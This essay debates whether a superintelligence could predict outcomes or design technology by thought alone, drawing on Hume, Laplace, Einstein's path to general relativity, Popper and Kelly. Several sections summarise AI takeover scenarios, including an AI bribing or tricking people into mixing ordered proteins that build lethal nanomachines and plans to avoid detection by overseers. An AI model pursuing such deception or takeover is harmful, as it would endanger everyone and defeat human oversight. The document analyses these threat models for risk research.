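# Whether a superintelligence could predict real-world consequences without experiments

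## What it means to predict without testing

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. People who study its dangers disagree about how much it could foresee by thought alone. Some expect it to work out the results of its actions, or design new machines and medicines, largely from what humanity already knows. Others expect it to wait for experiments, as human scientists do. An experiment is a deliberate change to a system, made to see what happens.

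Suppose a chemist has made a new molecule that ought to lower blood pressure, and the question is whether it will help or harm patients. From the known laws of physics and chemistry, a reasoner can work out roughly how the molecule dissolves and which of its bonds will survive stomach acid. Existing data, meaning everything measured or written down before the question came up, include trials of related molecules and long records of their side effects. Passive observation, which is recording what a system does without changing it, can add new data. For example, some people may carry a gene variant that weakens the protein the drug should block, and a researcher can follow their health for years. Nobody can passively observe the drug itself, because nobody has taken it yet. A simulation computes a system's behaviour from a model of it, and might calculate how tightly the molecule binds to its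 target. In an experiment, the chemist would give the drug to cells, then to rats, then to volunteers, with a second group taking a dummy pill for comparison.

Drug developers draw on all five. The dispute is over how much of the last one a far better reasoner could drop.

### Four claims under one name

"Predicting without experiments" can mean several things, and people on both sides slide between them. For the blood pressure drug they come to this:

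- Predicting with no data at all: the reasoner knows logic and mathematics, has never met a human body or any record of one, and deduces what the drug will do.
- Predicting with existing data only: it reads everything in the world's journals, databases and hospital files, and then answers.
- Predicting with new passive observation: it may also watch, for instance by following the carriers of the gene variant, but it may not intervene.
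- Predicting with a few well-chosen experiments: it tests the drug on liver cells and twenty volunteers, and skips the rest of the usual programme.

Nobody in the dispute claims that a superintelligence could predict real-world consequences without any data. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among the writers who expect most from pure thought. Yet in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that even a civilisation of extremely intelligent reasoners would sometimes have to wait for results. So a critic who shows that a mind in an empty room could learn nothing about the human liver has not refuted anyone's position. It would also be a mistake to conclude that clever researchers could manage with no tests because they can manage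 with three where others needed thirty.

In the existing-data claim, "without experiments" means without new experiments. The reasoner can still use the many experimental results already published in journals.

How plausible any of these claims is depends on the question. It is easier to predict from theory whether the pill dissolves in water than whether it destroys the liver of one patient in ten thousand. Testing the pill on twenty volunteers would almost certainly not reveal that liver damage either.

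### Hume and the need for experience

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued against predicting from no data in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He imagined Adam, newly created and with perfect powers of reason. Hume held that Adam could not have told from water's clearness and flow that he could drown in it, or from a fire's glow and heat that it would burn him to death. Mathematics would not have helped him either, because, as Hume wrote, geometry helps an engineer apply a law of motion to a machine, but people discover the law itself through experience.

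Hume then went further and raised what philosophers now call the problem of induction. Bread has nourished people so far, so everyone expects the next loaf to nourish them too. That expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. The principle cannot be strictly proved, since there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes its course. Its past success cannot justify it either, because inferring that it will keep working already assumes it. Immanuel Kant replied that the concept of cause is a precondition of having any experience at all. Other philosophers have looked for an argument only that the next loaf will probably nourish. Hume wrote that he was quite satisfied with the inference as an agent, and wanted to know its foundation only as a philosopher.

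Hume's problem of induction applies equally to predictions based on experiments and predictions based on existing records. A trial with three thousand patients is also a collection of past cases, and a doctor who prescribes the drug to the next patient relies on the Uniformity Principle as much as a theorist who extrapolates from old records. The two predictions differ in how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

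### Bayesian updating

Hume also asked why a hundred similar instances should persuade anyone when a single one does not. Bayesian updating offers a working answer if the reasoner starts with some probabilities. The reasoner revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what they then observed.

Suppose that of 100 earlier molecules like the chemist's, 10 proved safe and effective and 90 did not. Before any test, the new one has a 10% chance of being good. The chemist now runs a test on rats that 80% of good molecules pass and 20% of bad ones pass as well. Out of the 100, that makes 8 good molecules that pass and 18 bad ones. The new molecule passes, so it belongs among those 26, and its chance of being good is

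0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

If it passes a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the figure rises to 64%. A third pass raises it to 88%.

Reasoning can replace some testing by improving the starting probability. A reasoner that understood the older records better than the chemist did might have seen that this molecule lacks the feature that made most of its relatives toxic, and started at 40%. One pass would then raise the probability to 73%, higher than the chemist reached after two passes. But if good and bad molecules passed the rat test equally often, a pass would not change the probability, however capable the reasoner.

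The amount that one observation can teach is also limited. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, notes that each bit of unpredicted information can eliminate at most half the probability assigned to the hypotheses. (A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely.) Singling out one of a thousand equally probable hypotheses therefore takes about ten such answers. Yudkowsky thinks human scientists learn far less from their observations than this limit allows.

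### Laws, states and Laplace's intellect

Hume's Adam has perfect reason and no experience. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the other extreme in *Essay on probabilities* (1814), an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse it all. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect, and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

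Later writers named this figure Laplace's demon and often took it for a boast about what science can do. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) calls the demon a straw man that Laplace set up to make a point about ignorance. Laplace's text supports that reading, since he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence. He added that the path of a single molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from what we do not know. He used probability to deal with that ignorance, and the rest of the essay is about probability.

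Laplace's demon is useful because it combines abilities that a predictor could have separately. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) lists three: unlimited computing power, knowledge of the true laws by which a system changes, and knowledge of its exact starting state. (According to the paper, if the universe contains real chance, the demon would give perfect probabilities instead of certainties.) A superintelligence would presumably have a great deal of computing power, but that wouldn't by itself give it the other two. General laws hold for every patient who will ever take the blood pressure drug. A particular patient's state includes the enzymes in her liver and the other pills she took this morning, which someone has to observe because theory can't supply them. A blood test may be enough for that, whereas a gap in the laws may call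 for an experiment.

Astronomy shows how far a reasoner can go with past observations and a known law. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter its path, and put its closest approach to the Sun at about the beginning of April 1759. Neither man could experiment on a comet, so they relied on old sightings, the law of gravity and a great deal of arithmetic. Laplace held up the comet's return as a triumph of the method, but he did not think most of nature could be predicted this way. Where many disturbing causes mix, he wrote in a later chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, investigators can make out the phenomena only by making many observations.

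An error in the laws can damage a prediction more than an error in the starting state. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices, both with unlimited computing power, and ask them to forecast the number of fish in a pond. The senior apprentice knows the true law of the population but can measure the starting number only roughly. The junior measures no better, and his law is slightly wrong, by at most 0.005 in any one week on a scale from 0 to 1. The pond is a chaotic system, one in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so neither can predict the exact number for long. The senior apprentice's probabilities stay sound. The junior's agree with hers fairly well after four weeks, but after eight the two forecasts hardly overlap, and he rates as very likely things that do not happen.

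Forecasting an outcome also differs from choosing an action whose outcome is easy to forecast. A doctor who cannot tell how a patient will react to a new drug may still be able to prescribe an older drug that they know will work well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the builders of the GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not, so that the satellites would work whether or not the theory was true. The builders therefore did not have to settle the question before launch. A planner who can choose actions this way needs to predict less than a forecaster who must answer any question that comes up, as long as the planner can predict the outcome of some adequate action.

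### Why the question matters for catastrophic risk

Some accounts of how AI could destroy humanity depend on new technology working the first time. The best known is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. In it, an AI system with internet access sends DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds self-replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in human bodies and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently intelligent system could do, and does not claim it would happen exactly this way.

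Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, replied that the scenario tacitly assumes the system can design all this from the data it has and carry it out without long trial and error. The plan therefore needs first-try success, meaning that a new design works the first time someone carries it out. The plan also has to go unnoticed, which failed attempts make harder because they take time and leave behind orders, equipment and puzzled technicians. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about destroying the world's AI chips, saying that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at that because people will notice.

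Not every scenario requires a system to predict new physics or biology without experiments. Sokolsky lists others, such as tricking a government into a nuclear war, and observes that some of them require only what humans can already do. A system that took that route would still need to predict how people behave. Whether a hostile AI would win is also an open question. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counted it among three that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not conclusively answer.

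Humans also need to get things right the first time. The central worry of *AGI Ruin* is that the builders of a dangerously capable system must give it safe goals on the "first critical try", because a fatal mistake would leave nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky argues that human science usually relies on unlimited retries and will not have them here. His case therefore depends on a difference in degree, with a superintelligence needing far fewer attempts than human engineers do.

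A similar argument arises over how fast AI could improve itself. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate. The sceptic says that AI research depends on experiments, which take computing power, and that extra researchers cannot get round this by thinking. The advocate answers that well-designed experiments would still allow very fast progress. They are arguing about an experimental bottleneck, the point at which waiting for test results limits progress more than thinking does.

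There are three main positions in these debates. The first is that a superintelligence could replace most experiments with thought. The second is that knowledge of complex systems comes only from testing them, so even a very capable reasoner would have to wait for results. The third is that experiments remain necessary, but a better reasoner would need fewer of them and would finish them faster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thought can make a test unnecessary and that intelligence makes the remaining tests quicker and more informative.

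## The case that thinking can replace most experiments

Yudkowsky made the case in 2008 with a short story, *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average person would score 140 on today's IQ scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. Once a second, a single star grows 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The stars lie all over the galaxy, yet the changes reach Earth at regular intervals. If brightening counts as one and dimming as zero, the changes carry one bit per second.

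The analysts start with only this string of bits. After 96 bits they can see that each group of 32 closely resembles the group before it, so the sender has not compressed the message. After about five hours the message begins to nearly repeat itself, which means it comes in rows of 512 groups. The flickering stops after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half after it began. The result looks like a picture, but neighbouring groups differ less along the rows than down the columns, which would not happen in an ordinary flat image.

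After years of work, two explanations remain. One is that the grid is a projection, something like a shadow, of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the rows already seen, the researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

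Ten years later a second grid arrives. Within 128 bits it is clear that the grid fits objects that have moved slightly in the five-dimensional space, and that it fits none of the leading automaton theories. Physicists write down equations of motion. The third grid carries information about acceleration and leads to a major revision, the fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as the physicists expect. The civilisation has worked out much of the physics of another universe from seven still frames, without ever interacting with it.

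At the end of the story, humanity turns out to be in the position of an AI, running inside a computer that belongs to slow and not very intelligent aliens. Humans talk their way onto the aliens' network, read a handful of their physics papers, solve their version of protein folding, and trick somebody into mixing vials that arrived in the post, which produces a mixture that builds nanomachines. The plan is the same as the one in *AGI Ruin*, and it works on the first try. It takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans.

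Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein did not come "within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. He says a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The limit on how much can be learned from each bit, he says, is far higher than anything in the story.

The story can't show that real data hold this much information, because Yudkowsky chose the alien physics and made it simple enough to guess. Its civilisation also depends on new observations more than the moral suggests. The second grid showed in about two minutes which of the two theories was right, a question that decades of brilliant thought would not have settled. The third grid then overturned part of the physics that had survived. So the story supports prediction from passive observation with occasional new data more strongly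 than prediction from existing data alone.

### Six substitutes for a test

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more practical answer in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They list six ways a fast, capable mind could use extra thinking to reduce its need for tests.

A superintelligence could sometimes find the answer in old data. Yudkowsky and Soares mention robots that learn to move in simulation, but their main example is Einstein and the orbit of Mercury. A superintelligence could also find a faster test that is about as reliable. Astronomers waited for a solar eclipse to check Einstein's theory, but a civilisation with spaceflight could have checked it in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites.

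The third substitute is to run many weak tests in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares give no example, but the blood pressure drug can illustrate the idea. Suppose that 60% of good molecules pass a quick test on cells, and 40% of bad ones pass too. One pass hardly changes the odds. A good molecule that takes twenty such tests will on average pass twelve and fail eight, and that result raises a 10% chance of being good to 36%, slightly more than the 31% from one pass on the rat test. This calculation holds only if the tests' errors are independent, and tests on cells in a dish share some errors, since all twenty will miss a danger that appears only in a whole liver.

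A superintelligence could also combine several tests into one experiment. For instance, a researcher could vary the dose, the rats' diet and a second medicine in the same trial, in different combinations, and calculate the effect of each. The data would be harder to interpret, but the extra analysis would take a superintelligence less time than waiting for separate trials.

The fifth idea is to build instruments that do the experiments faster. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one after another, an AI might order a single bacterium whose genes contain the instructions for all of them. It might even design the bacterium to respond to radio signals, so the AI wouldn't have to wait for human technicians. But somebody would first have to get the bacterium to work, which biologists usually do by testing, and the approach would save time only after that.

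Finally, a planner can take its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that would work whichever one is true. The two clocks on the GPS satellites are an example. This eliminates the need for a test, provided that one of the guesses is true and such a device is possible.

Only the first and last of these substitutes require no test. The other four are cleverer ways to test, so someone who believes experiments will always be necessary could accept them all.

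Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people attacking a bottleneck. Its planners expected reading the human genome to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using improved methods and equipment. That is good evidence that measurement can be sped up. But the scientists still had to read the sequence from real DNA rather than deduce it, and their improvements cut the total time by only about 13%. A superintelligence might have found the better methods in the first year instead of the eleventh, though we can't tell from the project's record how much of the improvement came from thinking and how much from trying out machines.

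### What the 2025 answer concedes

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that thinking a thousand times faster would not make technology arrive a thousand times sooner. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is two and a half times faster. They conclude that the need for experimental data may limit how quickly an AI can act, but that the limit is probably much weaker than people imagine.

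This is a more modest claim than the one in the 2008 story, where the data already contain nearly everything and only the intelligence to interpret them is scarce. In the 2025 answer, some of the necessary information is missing from the data, and even an excellent reasoner has to collect it. The two texts don't directly contradict each other, because the story is about how much a mind could learn from a given set of data, while the 2025 answer is about how long a project takes. Still, a plan that has to succeed on the first try is more likely to fail if the 2025 version is right. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how many tests a given project would still need, or how long those tests would take.

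### The data behind general relativity

Both the story and the 2025 answer rely on Einstein. In November 1915, he finished general relativity, which treats gravity as a curving of space and time by matter. Yudkowsky wrote in *Einstein's Speed*, another essay from May 2008, that Einstein had almost no experimental data to go on. In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein sat in an armchair and thought about how a well-designed universe ought to behave. He had already decided that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room was moving. He then extended this principle to acceleration and looked for the simplest law that would fit.

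John Norton, a historian of physics, partly agrees. In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (2020), he writes that most discoveries in physics began with new measurements that implicitly contained the theory, which somebody then worked out. Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), which deals with motion and the speed of light, came out of the nineteenth century's many results on electricity and magnetism. But Norton thinks the most important empirical guide to general relativity was a fact physicists had known since Galileo and Newton, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration whatever their mass.

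A body's inertial mass is its resistance to being pushed, and its gravitational mass is how strongly gravity pulls on it. Nothing in Newton's physics requires the two to be equal. Loránd Eötvös looked for a difference between them and found none. He used a torsion balance, a bar on a fine wire that would twist if gravity and inertia acted in different proportions on the materials at its two ends. Roll, Krotkov and Dicke, in *The Equivalence of Inertial and Passive Gravitational Mass*, describe this null result as the assumption on which Einstein founded general relativity. If gravity pulls on everything in proportion to its inertia, a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and Einstein developed his theory from that idea.

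The new theory also had to be consistent with special relativity, and therefore with a century of electrical experiments. It had to conserve energy and momentum. And it had to give nearly the same answers as Newton's law wherever Newton's law worked, which meant agreeing with more than two hundred years of astronomy.

The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had measured about 45 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law could account for, with an uncertainty of 5. Detecting so small a discrepancy required a long series of precise observations and a very careful calculation of the other planets' effects on Mercury's orbit.

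So Einstein used little new data and a great deal of old data, most of it compressed into laws that other people had found. Yudkowsky makes a similar point, writing that Einstein was "still data-driven" and learned the general character of physical law from the laws already known. A superintelligence that had read everything humans have written would start with the same data, so the example supports the claim that existing data can sometimes be enough. But it doesn't support the claim about the webcam and the apple, because the measurements that guided Einstein were too fine for a camera to capture, and several of them came from experiments.

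### Einstein's wrong turn

Yudkowsky also wrote that Einstein used Mercury only at the end, as a check, and never made a mistake that he needed more experimental evidence to correct. But Einstein had Mercury in mind from the beginning. *The Origins of General Relativity*, from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, quotes a 1907 letter in which he hoped that a new theory of gravity would explain the planet's orbit.

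In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann wrote down field equations, which relate matter to gravity, that were very close to the final ones. They rejected these equations, which Einstein wrongly thought failed certain requirements. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, trace the rejection to how he used coordinates at the time. Coordinates are the labels physicists attach to points in space and time. In June 1913 he and Grossmann published a different set of equations, now known as the *Entwurf* (draft) theory.

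Einstein soon had a sign that the draft theory was wrong. That same month, he and his friend Michele Besso calculated what it implied for Mercury's orbit. They first got about 1,800 arcseconds per century, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The corrected figure is 18, and the theory needed about 43. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report that the two men looked for other effects to supply the missing 25 or so. They tried the Sun's rotation, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and carried on with the theory for two more years.

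Einstein gave up his 1913 draft theory of gravity in the autumn of 1915. In September he found that it did not treat rotation as he had believed, and in October he found that his proof of its uniqueness was faulty. In November he went back to his equations from 1912 and corrected them twice within three weeks. The new theory gave 43 arcseconds per century for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The draft theory had given 18, which he later listed among his reasons for dropping it.

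The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised much of this in the comments under *Einstein's Speed*. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and added that Einstein was not even close to a Bayesian superintelligence.

Einstein's wrong turn is awkward for the view that he found general relativity by thought alone, but it is also the best evidence in his story for the power of thought. He needed no new measurements to get from the equations he rejected in 1912 to those he published in 1915. Throughout that time, physicists knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, they knew the speed of light, and they knew of the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. A misunderstanding about coordinates and a faulty proof delayed him, and a better reasoner could have caught both without an experiment. On this evidence, a superintelligence in 1912 might well have found the theory three years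 earlier than he did.

The harder problem is how such a reasoner would know that it was right. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance* addresses this. A journalist reportedly asked Einstein what he would do if the eclipse observations contradicted his theory, and Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends the remark by pointing out that picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes at least 27 bits of evidence. If Einstein had enough evidence to pick the right equations out of all the possible ones, having only just enough would be a strange coincidence. He probably had much more, and so was entitled to be nearly certain.

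The argument is sound for a theory that is correct. But Einstein had also picked out the draft equations from all the possible ones, and in 1914 he published a long exposition arguing that no others would do. He could have defended his confidence then in the same words. A historian who knows that Einstein succeeded can use Yudkowsky's reasoning to infer how much evidence he must have had, but Einstein could not have used it in 1914 to see that he was about to fail. His guiding principles were not a reliable signal either. Norton points out that Einstein hoped to derive a body's inertia entirely from the other matter in the universe, and that the finished theory does not do this.

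*Einstein's Speed* gives a similar warning. We remember the people who reached the right answer first from scanty evidence, but Yudkowsky tells readers not to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. He advises them to rely on it only where experiments are too costly or dangerous.

### Whether old evidence counts

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Einstein's theory of general relativity was clearly correct before anyone tested it on new data, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. In their view, human scientists refused to count the orbit as evidence only because the measurement was older than the theory. They call the requirement for new observations a "crutch" for a civilisation prone to hindsight, confirmation bias and cheating.

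The rule against counting already known results as evidence exists because a theorist who knows the answer can adjust a theory until it gives that answer. Einstein's failure with the draft theory helps the case for thinking over experiment, because he and Besso tried to adjust the theory and found nothing in it they could freely change. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) notes that his method of calculation in 1915 was virtually identical to the one in the 1913 manuscript. Only the new theory gave the right number, which is strong evidence for it even though the measurement was already known.

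Einstein's conduct also shows why scientists want the crutch. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit his theory, he set the result aside, and when it did fit, he had heart palpitations. Janssen and Renn think it was reasonable to keep working on a theory that explained less than half of the discrepancy. But someone who excuses a theory's failures and celebrates its successes will end up too confident, and an outsider who sees only the successes cannot correct for that. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a good reasoner need not have these faults. That may be true of a superintelligence, which could give every piece of old evidence its proper weight. But this assumes the system was built to reason that way, and Einstein's high intelligence did not prevent these faults in him.

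### The 1919 eclipse

Starlight passing close to the Sun should bend, making the star appear slightly out of place. Einstein's final theory predicted a shift of 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. Physicists could get half of that, 0.87, from Newton's law by treating light as something that falls. Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse. British teams tested the predictions by passive observation rather than experiment when they photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919 from Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa.

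Yudkowsky and Soares write that the 1919 eclipse result "accorded precisely" with Einstein's theory. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written that the measurement was too imprecise to be reliable and had favoured Einstein essentially by luck. The evidence in Kennefick (2009), *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, supports a position between these two. The best instrument in Brazil measured a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds, with an error of 0.18. A second instrument lost focus and gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, and Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, set its result aside. Critics later suspected bias. Kennefick answers that Dyson was sceptical of the theory, and that a 1979 reanalysis of the same plates gave 1.90 for the good instrument and 1.55 for the faulty one. The observations could rule out the Newtonian value with fair confidence but could not confirm Einstein's to any great precision.

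The eclipse observations checked a quantity that nobody had measured before, and they persuaded people whom the evidence from Mercury's orbit had not. Dyson knew about that evidence and still wrote that the eclipse result was contrary to his expectations.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theory waited eight years for this test, and that the wait blocked no real progress. The theory was only three and a half years old in May 1919, so they are presumably counting from 1911, when Einstein first published a prediction for the bending of starlight. That prediction was 0.87 arcseconds, half the right value. He found the other half by completing the theory, without eclipse data, which is a point in favour of thought. But bad weather and the First World War had spoiled several earlier attempts at the measurement. The main rival to Einstein's draft theory at the time, a theory by the Finnish physicist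 Gunnar Nordström, predicted no bending at all. *Genesis of general relativity* (2012) describes Nordström's theory as simpler and more natural than Einstein's draft, so a reasoner who went by simplicity would have preferred it. A successful measurement in 1914 would have found about twice the bending that Einstein's draft allowed. That would have counted heavily against both theories, more than a year before Einstein found his mistake by thinking.

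## The case that knowledge of the world requires tests

People who hold that knowledge comes from testing argue that nobody, however intelligent, can know a theory is right until somebody checks it. Einstein's 1913 draft of general relativity, for example, turned out to be wrong.

### Bacon and Popper

In *Novum Organum* (1620), the English philosopher Francis Bacon criticized scholars who jumped from a few familiar cases to sweeping principles and then deduced everything else from them. He wrote that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times over than the subtlety of argument".

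Bacon also wrote that all the wits of all the ages together would make no great progress in science by "anticipations", his word for rash conclusions drawn from a few instances. He compared scholars who relied on the number or sharpness of their wits to men trying to move a huge obelisk with their bare hands. A sober onlooker would think the men mad. If they sent for more men, then kept only the strongest, and finally oiled and trained their muscles, he would think them madder at every step, because they lack machinery.

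In the same aphorism where he called nature subtler than argument, Bacon wrote that principles properly drawn from particular cases easily lead to new ones, so he did not rule out predicting new things by thought. He objected to reasoning from too little data, and a superintelligence would start with the results of four more centuries of experiments. We can't tell from his obelisk comparison whether those results are enough for a given question.

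The philosopher Karl Popper was less hopeful than Bacon about collecting cases. In his view, no number of agreeing observations can prove a general hypothesis, though a failed prediction can refute one. Scientists therefore propose hypotheses and try to refute them, and those that survive remain provisional. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, applies Bacon's and Popper's ideas to superintelligence. Luuk argues that it could produce hypotheses quickly but would still have to wait while physical tests rejected most of them.

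Popper's account requires a test, but existing data can provide it. For example, Einstein's draft theory conflicted with measurements of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had made long before. A fast reasoner could propose and refute a great many hypotheses this way before it ran out of existing results to check them against.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict future knowledge. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no scientific method can predict this growth because people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. He concluded that no scientific method can predict the course of history. He added that he had a proof, published later, that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist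 or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He accepted that economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

The Mises Wire article *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the key step in Popper's argument is true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The remark is correct, but it doesn't establish that the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, Popper's definition of future knowledge doesn't establish that there will be any. The article still expects unforeseen discoveries to shape history, but only as a guess based on the past record.

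Even a sound version of Popper's argument would not show that discoveries need experiments. A mathematician cannot give today the proof she will find next year, but she does not need a laboratory to find it. If a superintelligence worked out the next century's biology in an afternoon, it would have made the discoveries early, which Popper's argument allows. His argument is more of a problem for a plan whose later steps depend on discoveries the planner has not yet made.

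### Thinkism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He wrote *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, in response to a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which a new AI acquires advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly thinks this scenario confuses intelligence with work.

Kelly's main example is ageing. He says that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Biologists would have to collect it through experiments, and living things take days, months or years to respond, however fast the biologist thinks. Kelly expects the same delay with simulation. A computer can run a model of a cell much faster than a cell lives, but researchers still have to check the model against real cells, which develop at their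 usual pace.

*The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement on The Technium, adds that the best theories and experiments do not always come from the smartest scientists, and that persistent or imaginative ones often do better. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the differences in intelligence among working scientists are small compared with the gap between them and a superintelligence.

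Kelly grants that such a system would probably speed up discovery considerably and ask questions no human would ask. Much of his case is against instant results. For instance, he says no AI could study the existing reactor experiments and produce working nuclear fusion in a day. Someone could agree and still expect fusion in two years instead of thirty. His claim about ageing goes further, since it concerns what the literature contains, but he doesn't estimate how much more a better reader could learn from it.

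He also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a machine that smashes particles together. That goes too far, because reasoning led physicists to predict the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the origin of mass, in 1964, 48 years before they detected it at a collider. But their theory did not specify the particle's mass, which physicists had to measure, and others had proposed theories without the particle.

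The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies, again citing the Higgs boson, that discoveries made by reasoning became knowledge only when experiments confirmed them. But he defines knowledge as the set of propositions that experiments have confirmed, so reasoning alone could never produce knowledge of nature in his sense. A planner needs only true beliefs and enough confidence to act on them, and physicists could have had both about some properties of the Higgs boson before 2012.

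### What intelligence works on

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a substance that solves any problem if there is enough of it. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he calls intelligence "a gadget", an algorithm that solves certain problems in certain environments but perhaps not other problems in other environments. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he contrasts Laplace's demon with real knowers, who must learn about the world by engaging with it one subject at a time. He writes that knowledge comes from forming explanations and testing them against reality, and that a faster algorithm is no substitute for this.

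In Luuk's summary, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. A more intelligent system gets more skill out of the same amount of experience, so a superintelligence would need less experience than a human for each new skill, though the definition doesn't specify how much less. It would fit a machine that needs two tests where a chemist needs thirty. Pinker's statement, which is about where knowledge comes from, also leaves open how many explanations a good reasoner would have to test.

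Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI can learn quickly from what humans already know. They argue that to go further in medicine or economic policy, it would probably have to experiment on people and organisations. In their view, such experiments burden society, which will not and should not let developers multiply them rapidly. They also think some events are nearly unpredictable, and don't expect AI to be meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting things like elections.

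The limit on experiments comes from laws and public tolerance, so it would constrain a drug company much more than a system willing to break the law. But such a system would still need the results, and experiments on thousands of people would be hard to hide.

### A machine made of unfamiliar parts

One critic of the scenario in *AGI Ruin* argues that a superintelligence would need tests to develop microscopic self-replicating machines that are not made from living cells. The critic accepts that it might learn from far less data than humans need, but says it would still need some. To design such a machine, it would have to know how the parts interact with one another and with their surroundings, and there are no records of this because nobody has made the parts. The system would therefore need good laboratories, first for experiments on the parts and then for prototypes, along with detailed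 reports of how each prototype failed. The critic claims only that human operators could delay the machines' development, possibly for years, not that the machines are impossible.

One of the four objections the critic considers is that engineers already build complex machines from blueprints, and the machines work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board, have a factory make it, and stand a good chance of seeing it work when switched on. The critic answers that manufacturers have exhaustively tested every chip on the board, and that each chip behaves very predictably within its stated limits. No such catalogue of tested parts exists for the new machine. This is a good answer, but it also shows that once somebody has studied a set of parts thoroughly, a designer might combine them in many new ways with few further trials.

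Another objection is that a superintelligence could simulate the machine, because physicists know the laws that govern matter at that scale. The critic agrees about the laws but says nobody can use them to calculate the behaviour of a large system exactly. Physicists use approximations and rely on experiments to justify what they leave out. A commenter replied that a designer can also check an approximation against a more exact calculation, or against measurements that are already public. Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have ruled out AI's success at predicting protein shapes.

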